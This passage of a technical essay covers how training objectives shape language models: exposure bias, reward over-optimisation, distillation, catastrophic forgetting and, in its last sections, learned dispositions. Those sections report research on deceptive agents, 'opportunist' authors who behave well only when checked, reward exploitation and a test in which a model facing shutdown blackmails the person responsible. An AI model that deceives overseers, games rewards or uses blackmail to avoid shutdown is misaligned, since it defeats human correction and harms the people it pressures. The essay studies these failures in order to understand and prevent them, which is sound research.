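Recent work on distillation also finds drift. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter student's predictions after its own text with its predictions after its teacher's text, and finds that the difference grows with length. Some of that growth may not be error, because two texts about the same problem also diverge in content as they go on. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports a widening gap for a model that handles both images and text, but its measure is a running total, which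 would grow even if each token's extra error stayed constant.

Sinha and colleagues' experiment separates the effects better. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best of them in this test, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake more than half the time. The researchers then edited the conversation to make a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong, and checked whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but they also did worse after a faulty one.

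A page of sums with several wrong answers probably comes from a careless writer, so even a perfect model of human text would predict more wrong answers. More data or a larger model would make that prediction more accurate rather than remove it. This effect therefore isn't quite exposure bias in the original sense.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't have the problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. But these models also answered each turn without access to their earlier reasoning, and deleting the history helped ordinary models too. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from training on the models' own samples.

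### What a reward on human text can't reach

Tilting the corpus can help with mistakes that people also make. Suppose 5% of human texts with a faulty opening recover, and those texts get ten times the weight of the ones that don't. Whole-text tilting then raises the rate of recovery after such openings from 5% to 34%.

Tilting the corpus can't directly lower the probability of a sentence that only the model would write. The weighted loss has one term for each text in the corpus, so a sentence that isn't in the corpus has no term and is never scored. Training lowers its probability only indirectly, by raising the probability of other texts, and the objective doesn't depend on how bad the sentence is. In the earlier example, the pretrained model produced garbled text 4.9% of the time. If the rest of its output matched the tilted corpus perfectly, the garbled text would add 0.05 to the forward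 KL. Dangerous commands produced at the same rate would add the same amount.

In own-sample tilting, about a third of all groups of eight rollouts from that model would contain some garbled text, which the reward could penalize directly. The method can also teach recovery without anyone describing what recovery looks like. Suppose a model slips early in 20% of its solutions and still reaches the right answer in a tenth of those, while solutions without a slip always succeed. Keeping only the correct solutions gives a training set in which 2.4% contain a slip, and every one of those recovers. A model that fitted this set perfectly would slip less often and would always recover. In practice, it would have few examples of recovery to learn from, and none for kinds of slip the original model never recovers from.

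### Can a corpus teach recovery?

Ordinary writing contains few corrections because people delete their mistakes before anyone reads the text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether adding mistakes and corrections to the corpus would help. They pretrained small models on computer-generated school mathematics problems, whose solutions name and calculate one quantity at a time. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on. Before each step, the researchers inserted this mistake with a chosen probability, followed by a marker for going back and then the correct step.

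All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more inserted mistakes saw fewer problems. These are the results for one set of problems that were harder than any in training:

| Chance of an inserted mistake at each step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% |
| 5% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 94.5% |

Models trained with a 20% rate of inserted mistakes made few of their own, going back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The inserted mistakes were spread at random over many wrong quantities, so the correct step usually remained the most likely, and the models chose likely steps. At a 50% rate, they went back two to four times on harder problems, but leaving the wrong steps out of the loss reduced that number.

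Spotting a mistake was much easier than correcting it. Even in models trained only on correct solutions, the internal activity often showed that a step had gone wrong. Using this signal to make a model try the step again raised accuracy only from 78% to 80% on a similar set of problems. Fine-tuning a small number of extra parameters on corrected mistakes after pretraining didn't bring a model trained on correct solutions up to the level of one pretrained on corrected mistakes. Fine-tuning all of its parameters did, but took as much training as the original pretraining.

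So a corpus can teach recovery, in a setting where the researchers knew the model's typical mistake and a program could write the correction. A cruder method copies a later step of the solution to an earlier place and treats it as the mistake. It worked nearly as well, which makes the approach more practical for real mathematics. For open-ended text, nobody has a list of the mistakes a future model will make. Developers can collect some from an existing model, or add harmful openings with safe continuations to the pretraining data, but the next model may go wrong in other ways.

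A teacher model can correct the mistakes a student actually makes. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a DAgger-inspired method in which the student writes a solution and the teacher's probabilities provide a score for every token. In one example, the tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning got heavy penalties, while the wrong final answer got almost none because it was predictable from the preceding tokens. The method raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% on a mathematics competition. Extrapolating from its own fine-tuning run, the company estimates that further fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation for the same gain.

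The teacher has its own form of exposure bias. *Backtracking When It Strays* finds that the teacher's predictions drift as it reads more of the student's text, since it rarely generates such text. Its corrections may therefore be least reliable in long, confused solutions, where they are most needed.

### When the scorer is wrong

When the scorer makes a mistake, a tilted corpus gives the wrong weight to texts that somebody wrote, but it can't add new ones. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of a corpus and wrongly passes a kind of bad text that makes up one document in 10,000. After filtering, that kind makes up one document in 8,000, and the model learns it at about that rate. Conditional training has the same limit. Exponential weights can do more damage. With β = 0.1, overrating those documents by half a point multiplies their weight by 148 and raises their share to about 1.5%.

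Own-sample tilting with a KL penalty multiplies the model's probabilities in the same way. Without the penalty, or over repeated rounds, a kind of text that the scorer overrates can come to make up all of the model's output. Training also works as a search, because as the model writes more of this text, it produces new variants, some of which score even higher. These variants may look less and less like the text the scorer was trained on. A model that learns to exploit a reward may also misbehave in other situations.

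Researchers call the result over-optimisation: the measured reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic measurement. Because human judgements are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and supplied the "true" score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised GPT-3 models against those. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed these curves:

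Best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the smaller reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

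Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A KL penalty didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model. Like ending the run early, it only made training stop closer to that model, though the penalty's effect could depend on the experiment's settings.

Random noise in the reward can't easily explain the decline. If the reward is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any gain in reward is a gain in the true score, so the true score should keep rising. The decline suggests that the reward model systematically overrates certain kinds of text or occasionally makes very large errors.

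Over-optimisation occurs even with best-of-n, which never trains a model, so it doesn't require reinforcement learning. Choosing the top-scoring thousandth of a human corpus is also a strong selection and would presumably favour overrated texts, though Gao and colleagues didn't test this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the true score. So over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model or new samples either. Weak selection protects a mildly filtered corpus, as does the human origin of the text.

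Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. They find that the achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their results.

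The K part is the σ · √(2 · KL) relation from the tilting formula. The log M part arises because, in the paper's theoretical model, comparisons give no information about replies that nobody compared, so a developer can do no better than pick the best of the compared ones. The best of M draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by about σ · √(2 · log M), which grows so slowly that doubling the largest gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. Once K passes log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement and risks exploiting the reward.

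Real reward models generalise to replies that nobody compared, but the theory covers this only with a single constant for how much prompts overlap. The proof also requires developers to choose which pairs of replies to compare without knowing anything about the replies' quality. If they instead collect new judgements on the trained model's current replies, as DAgger does with its expert, they may catch the reward model's errors as the trained model starts to exploit them.

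## Does the difference come from who wrote the samples or from how the loss is measured?

When a model trains on its own samples, it learns from text it could already produce. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks why this should help when the scores come from a reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. Those comparisons hold all the available information about what people want. Turning them into a reward model can lose some of that information but can't add any, and sampling more text for the reward model to score can't add any either.

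The puzzle applies only to learned rewards. If a person or an answer-checking program scores each new sample, every score is new information.

### Two routes to the same model

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, sampling makes no difference. They use the standard model of preferences, in which people prefer text x₁ to text x₂ with probability

σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

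A language model π can serve as its own reward model, with r(x) = log π(x). Leaving aside the reference model, offline methods such as DPO fit this reward directly to preference comparisons. Online methods first fit a separate reward model, then train the language model on its own samples to maximise average reward plus entropy. The optimum is π(x) = exp(r(x))/Z.

If the two kinds of model can express exactly the same rewards, the best-fitting reward is log π̂(x), where π̂ is the model that the offline route finds. Since exp(log π̂(x)) is π̂(x), the online route also produces π̂. With a reference model, the proof must also assume that the network can represent the best unrestricted solutions.

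In practice the online route did better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, with DPO's loss on both routes. Offline training used the human comparisons. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones:

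| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra samples don't seem valuable in themselves, because nearly tripling the online training set barely changed the result. Swamy and colleagues propose instead that judging is often simpler than writing. You can check a route through a maze by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. With limited data, training may therefore find a good judge more easily than a good writer. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the writers that are optimal for some simple judge.

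They tested this by making judging as hard as writing. When the summaries were two words long, online training added about one percentage point at most. It added nothing when summaries were scored by their overlap with a particular reference summary, since a judge with access to that reference could copy it. Two-word summaries also leave almost no room for errors to accumulate, so exposure bias could explain that result equally well. The overlap test is better evidence because it kept the summaries at full length.

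On this account, most of the benefit comes from learning a separate judge, and sampling is a convenient way to apply that judge. If so, the advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons. In the experiments, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points no matter how much of the dataset the researchers used.

### Own samples and forgetting

Training on a new task often damages a model's existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of 3-billion-parameter models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning and forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning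 reached similar accuracy only with a loss of older abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with substantial losses.

To find out why, the researchers built a task small enough that they could train a network on it to completion. The network received a picture of a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity, so every even label was correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost.

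Forgetting depended closely on how far the network's answers on the new task had moved from its original answers. A quadratic curve based on the KL divergence, which measures this shift, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whatever the training method. Measures of how much the network's parameters changed accounted for only 34–58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

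Shenfeld and colleagues call this quantity, KL(π₀ || π_θ), "forward KL". It measures the divergence from the starting model to the tuned one, but the same term can also mean the divergence from a training target to the tuned model. If the tuned model perfectly matches a teacher that is very different from the starting model, forward KL is zero in the training sense but large in theirs.

If forgetting depends only on distance from the starting model, a well-chosen dataset should protect old abilities as well as reinforcement learning does. For the digit task, the researchers could compute the best labels exactly. Suppose the network initially assigns a picture a 30% probability of being labelled 4, 19% for 8, 1% for 0 and 50% for the odd digits combined. The nearest distribution that is always correct keeps the proportions among the even labels, giving 60%, 38% and 2%, and its KL from the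 original is 0.69. Labelling the picture 0 every time is just as correct but has a KL of 4.6.

In the digit task, supervised training on the ideal labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. So a fixed dataset was no disadvantage if fitting it required a small enough change to the network.

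The penalty on wrong answers doesn't explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. GRPO had little advantage over training only on the model's own correct answers, and on the chemistry questions an offline method that penalised wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

### Why would a mode-seeking method forget less?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their supervised training used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the changes in percentage points were:

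| New task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler policy-gradient method, which doesn't use GRPO's advantage estimates, learned less but forgot little in most cases.

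These results look odd because supervised training minimises forward KL, which is supposed to make the model cover the whole target distribution and so should preserve old abilities better. Chen and colleagues simulated the problem with bell curves, where one hump of the target stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. They stopped training when the model's overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9.

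When the model was a single bell curve, forward KL preserved more. Overlap with the old hump fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two bell curves, one already on the old hump and a spare one closer to the new task, reverse KL preserved more. Overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL and hardly at all under reverse KL. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new hump and left the other in place, while forward KL also drew probability away from the old hump.

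The simulation is less general than it looks. The forward-KL model was trained only on samples from the new hump, so its data contained no examples of what it was supposed to keep. A forward-KL model trained on samples from both humps would be penalized for losing either. The simulation's forward-KL model also needed a learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the parameters) 15 times as high as the reverse-KL model's, because it failed to learn the new task at the lower rate. When the researchers moved the new hump further away, the reverse-KL model began to forget as well.

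### A nearby target isn't enough

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the models' own correct answers, sampled once before training. This is rejection sampling, and by Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma, its target is the distribution nearest to the starting model among those that are always correct. The models forgot a lot, although training toward this target should have caused little forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it learned general knowledge this way, compared with 28.9 points when it learned from the larger model's answers.

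The model's KL from its starting point was 39 after training on its own answers, 48 after training on the larger model's answers, and 4 after GRPO. KL therefore separates GRPO from the two supervised methods but ranks those two in the wrong order for forgetting. Across all the models and tasks measured, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, much weaker than in the digit task.

Fine-tuning can evidently move a model well past a nearby target. Thinking Machines reports an even simpler case, in which Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions after supervised training on its own unfiltered samples. The average update should be zero at the start, because the data come from the model itself. But any finite batch differs a little from the model's distribution, so training on it changes the model slightly. The remaining samples then come from an earlier version of the model.

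When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, supervised training matched the accuracy of learning from the larger model and caused little or no forgetting. Developers may therefore get most of the protection against forgetting without sampling at every update.

On-policy distillation can also pull the model back, because its teacher stays fixed. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, mixed with chat replies sampled from the original model, and then used the original model as the teacher on unrelated chat prompts:

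| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The distillation stage restored most of the lost ability and didn't erase the new knowledge.

### Changing one thing at a time

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in who writes the training text, the direction of KL, the kind of feedback and often the learning rate. Distillation lets researchers change these separately. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student to match an 8-billion-parameter teacher on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Either the student or the teacher wrote the training texts. With each source of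 text, the researchers used forward and reverse KL between the two models' next-token probabilities, at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00005, and repeated every run three times.

Who wrote the samples hardly affected the best accuracy, which averaged 72% with student-written samples and 73% with teacher-written ones. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in all the forward-KL runs but ranged from 35% to 72% under reverse KL.

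Results on the medical questions show how the choices interact:

| Who wrote the texts | Forward KL, lower rate | Forward KL, higher rate | Reverse KL, lower rate | Reverse KL, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 67.0% | 55.7% | 69.3% | 59.3% |
| Teacher | 68.2% | 62.8% | 5.7% | 46.0% |

Reverse KL on the teacher's texts almost completely failed at the lower learning rate, though this result varied a lot between runs and rose to 27% when the teacher sampled more randomly. So there is a practical reason for the usual pairing of reverse KL with a model's own samples. Forward KL at the lower rate worked about equally well whether the teacher or the model being trained wrote the texts.

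Forgetting depended on the learning rate. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one, regardless of who wrote the texts. With forward KL, the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting with little or no loss of accuracy. In a repeat with Qwen models at the higher rate, texts that favoured the student's own choices even led to more forgetting.

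Piskorz and colleagues also tested a claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network because it uses the model's own samples. They found that 85–90% of parameters barely moved at the lower learning rate and 52–60% at the higher one, and who wrote the samples again made little difference. Shenfeld and colleagues had traced such sparse updates to rounding. When they stored the parameters more precisely, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

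### Why forward KL works with either author

The gradients help to explain the accuracy results. Before a network produces probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Let S(v) and T(v) be the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v. One step of training pushes the student's logit for v in proportion to

Forward KL: T(v) − S(v)

Reverse KL: S(v) · [D − log(S(v)/T(v))]

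where D is the reverse KL at that point in the text. The forward push always lies between −1 and 1. The reverse push has no such limit, and it vanishes when the student gives a token almost no probability.

With only two possible tokens, the pushes on one of them would be:

| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Forward push | Reverse push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.007 |
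| 50% | 0.1% | −0.50 | −1.73 |
| 50% | one in a million | −0.50 | −3.45 |

Texts written by the teacher contain many positions where the teacher gives high probability to a token that the student gives very little. Forward KL strongly raises the student's probability for that token, while reverse KL barely changes it. The student's own texts more often contain positions where the student gives high probability to a token that is very unlikely under the teacher, and reverse KL strongly lowers the student's probability there.

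Piskorz and colleagues prove that if two sources differ in only a small share of their texts, the average forward-KL update differs at most in proportion to that share, as long as the network's logits don't change too sharply with its parameters. Reverse KL has no general bound of this kind, because a single very implausible token can dominate the update. The proof covers only one update, so it doesn't guarantee that whole training runs will produce similar models.

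They then varied the source gradually, from texts that exaggerated the teacher's preferences to texts that exaggerated the student's. On the arithmetic task, forward KL stayed above 80% accuracy throughout. Reverse KL did well at the lower learning rate only when the texts leaned towards the student. Limiting the size of each update helped reverse KL considerably. Without that limit, reverse KL deteriorated while forward KL kept working.

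What the two divergences measure also depends on which model wrote the texts. Adding up forward KL over the tokens of the teacher's texts gives the forward KL between the two models' distributions over whole texts, and adding up reverse KL over the student's texts gives the reverse KL between those distributions. Using forward KL on the student's texts or reverse KL on the teacher's gives neither, although forward KL on the student's texts worked well.

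### Where the model's own samples did help

The arithmetic task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The students trained on three-number puzzles. On harder four-number puzzles, students that had learned from their own texts scored about 10–15% higher under both directions of KL. Less exposure bias could explain this, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

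The advantage didn't reliably last through further training. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best models were ones that had learned from the teacher's texts, although they had started near 0%. Some models that began well improved quickly and then collapsed.

Training on the student's own samples may also help with longer answers. The main tasks needed only about 100 tokens per answer. In a test on mathematics problems with answers of about 600 tokens, reverse KL on the student's own samples gave the highest accuracy. But the researchers ran each combination only once, and the best result for each was between 53.3% and 59.0%.

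The result was clearer for the students' style. When the researchers told a teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly every student switched to Spanish, except those trained with reverse KL on their own English texts. Neither reverse KL nor training on the student's own texts prevented the switch alone. The researchers suggest that the teacher still gave English continuations fairly high probability after an English beginning, so reverse KL penalized those students little for staying in English.

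### What can the experiments agree on?

The studies of forgetting disagree less than they seem to, because they use different training objectives. Many distributions can earn the same reward for correct answers, and training on the model's own samples steers it towards those close to its own distribution. A teacher's next-token probabilities specify a single distribution, regardless of who wrote the texts. Piskorz and colleagues' design therefore removes the main way that training on the model's own samples protected old abilities in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

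Distance from the starting model could also connect the two explanations. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that KL divergence from the starting model grows faster during supervised fine-tuning when the learning rate is higher. A high learning rate and text by an unfamiliar author could then both cause forgetting by moving the model further than the task requires. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may also come from learning more slowly. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but adapted the model to the new task more slowly.

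Who wrote the samples can also matter because of particular tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies tokens in the training text that contradict the model's confident predictions. These are common in outside text and, almost by definition, rare in the model's own samples. Leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. Some authors also suit a model better than others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), solutions written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

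The studies conflict over whether a low learning rate is enough to limit forgetting without giving up accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but left the model short of its target accuracy, even after ten passes through its own correct answers. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a low learning rate and small batches gained about as much as with other settings, forgot little or nothing, and could compete with an on-policy method designed to prevent forgetting. A single rate is unlikely to be safe for all models, since the 8-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues tested forgot badly at 0.000005, half the lower rate that Piskorz and colleagues used. Comparisons that use only one learning rate are therefore weak evidence about who should write the training text.

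Results from distillation also don't transfer directly to training with a reward. A teacher gives a probability for every possible token at every position, while a reward typically gives one number for a whole text. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, who raised a model's score on a mathematics competition to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. Forward KL is also much easier to use with a teacher, because with a reward it needs the importance weights that made training so noisy for Go and colleagues. Its stability in distillation may therefore not carry over.

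None of these experiments reweights a pretraining corpus. Piskorz and colleagues come closest with a variant that trains on the teacher's texts by forward KL, using one token sampled from the teacher at each position instead of the teacher's full probabilities. This loss is almost the same as that of ordinary pretraining, and the variant gave the same pattern of results. But the texts came from a larger model of the same family, and the student was already competent when training began. A model that starts from random parameters has no old abilities to lose. Its corpus also contains ordinary text alongside the favoured text, unlike the data in Chen and colleagues' simulation, so a forward-KL loss penalises it for giving low probability to either.

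## What dispositions does each method leave?

Developers can check how a model behaves in the situations they train and test it on. In any other situation, its behaviour depends on the general tendencies it has learned. Two models could give the same answers throughout training and behave very differently afterwards if one has learned to imitate conscientious writers and the other has learned to seek high scores.

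### Predictors and agents

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, distinguish two broad kinds of model that pretraining could produce. A predictor infers what sort of situation the text so far comes from and continues it accordingly. An agent chooses its output to bring about some result, which might be a low training loss or something unrelated to training. An agent with an unrelated goal would predict text well only to get through training with that goal intact, and Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent deceptive.

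Developers can steer a predictor by choosing the context. If a prompt looks like the work of a careful doctor, a good predictor continues as a careful doctor would. A deceptive agent would keep pursuing its own goal even if the prompt changed. A predictor can still be dangerous, because it will write what a malicious AI would write if the context suggests that one is the author. But Hubinger and colleagues think pretraining is less likely to produce deceptive agents than training on a goal such as satisfying human preferences. Once a model has learned a lot about the world, it needs to learn little more to aim at predicting text. Human preferences are much harder to specify, so training on them gives more of an advantage to an agent with a simpler goal of its own.

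Hubinger and colleagues treat the scraping and filtering of a corpus as part of what a model learns to predict, so training on a filtered corpus is still ordinary prediction. On this view, corpus tilting should produce a predictor of better-behaved authors. Hubinger and colleagues worry more about fine-tuning a model on its own output, which differs more from the pretraining data, may lead the model to imitate AIs, and can make the model's guesses self-fulfilling. They expect essentially the same result as from reinforcement learning if developers also select the output by reward. By that reasoning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning belongs with reinforcement learning, although it uses the same likelihood objective as pretraining.

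Reinforcement learning might still leave a predictor, now conditioned on text that earns a high reward. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis and consider it "plausible, but uncertain". They describe two ways it could fail. A pretrained model has to predict people who plan, so it already contains some machinery for planning. After training on a narrow goal such as helpfulness, the model could use that machinery to choose its own actions and lose the rest of the predictor. Alternatively, the kind of author whose text earns a high reward may be so complicated to describe that training instead produces something simpler, an agent that works out what will earn reward in each situation.

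The mathematics of the KL penalty supports the conditioning hypothesis, because the optimum is the pretrained model conditioned on the reward. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that real training departs from this optimum, for instance by losing variety, and may also do so in more dangerous ways. Training methods without the penalty don't have this optimum. Korbak leaves the question open and ends his thesis by proposing to study how different objectives encourage potentially dangerous capabilities such as agentic behaviour.

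### Which author does a reward select?

If a model is a predictor, tilting changes the mix of authors it predicts. The model's distribution is a sum over the authors who might have written a text:

π(x) = Σ π(author) · π(x | author)

After tilting, each author's share is

tilted(author) = π(author) · (average of exp(r(x)/β) over that author's texts) / Z

Suppose 60% of the authors are careless, 38% are conscientious, and 2% are opportunists who behave well only when they expect someone to check. The opportunists expect a check in all the texts that the reward scores. Careless authors' texts get an average weight of 0.1, and all other texts get a weight of 1. Tilting cuts the careless share to 13% and raises the conscientious share to 83%, but it also raises the opportunists' share to 4%. The ratio of conscientious authors to opportunists stays at 19 to 1 for every value of β, because the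 two groups' scored texts are equally good.

The same calculation applies whether the base is the corpus or the pretrained model. Hubinger and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with a reward for helpfulness could select "a very helpful AI" or an AI that is only pretending to be helpful. Both earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on how probable each one was in the base. The text about AI systems in the corpus could therefore matter a lot.

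### Documents about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the corpus. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the corpus, and repeated other documents to replace them. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

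The test described a situation to an "AI assistant" and offered two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' specification or to the assistant's own values. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action:

| Training text | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
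| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models were trained by plain maximum likelihood, so their differences come from the content of the corpus. Removing documents, which is corpus tilting in the strict sense, helped less than adding good examples. But other language models wrote the added documents, so adding them did more than reweight human writing. Each model also had only one training run, and a choice between two written options is better evidence of how a model predicts an AI assistant would behave than of what the model would do with real tools.

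The effect survived some further training. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on ranked pairs of replies. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with no added documents still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with aligned documents. The model that had read about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the one with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

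Adding the documents late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout training. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of base training, the misalignment rate after fine-tuning was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they spread about ten times as many documents over all of training. This comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity, but it shows a much smaller advantage for early training than Korbak and colleagues found with toxicity and personal data.

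### Does the effect survive reinforcement learning?

Tice and colleagues' later training used fixed data, so it didn't test whether the effect lasts when a model trains on its own samples. OpenAI's post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes such a test. (Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.) The researchers made three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

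On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On more realistic conversations, the models trained on either kind of document did about equally well, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. On these less familiar tests, additional reinforcement learning changed behaviour more than the choice of documents did.

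Documents about badly behaved AI helped about as much as documents about well-behaved AI, so the benefit may come from making the topic prominent rather than from the example the AI sets. However, the experiment used only one set of documents. It also differed from Tice and colleagues' in model size, the amount of training on the documents and what came afterwards, so it doesn't show which difference weakened the effect.

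Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a more lasting effect at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In one of their tests, a model reads emails saying that it will be shut down and finds information it could use to blackmail the person responsible. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmlessness.

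The later rewards could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results, since Anthropic's rewards reinforced the values in its documents and OpenAI's were unrelated to its documents. The documents also differed, because Anthropic's explained a set of values at length, while OpenAI's mostly described what an AI did in one situation. Neither company varied the rewards while keeping the documents the same.

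Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail to pretraining. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, and in an unfamiliar situation with tools the model seems to have fallen back on acting the way stories lead people to expect an AI to act. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. One would expect this from a predictor that had learned good behaviour as a trait of one particular character.

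### How easily does later training override the documents?

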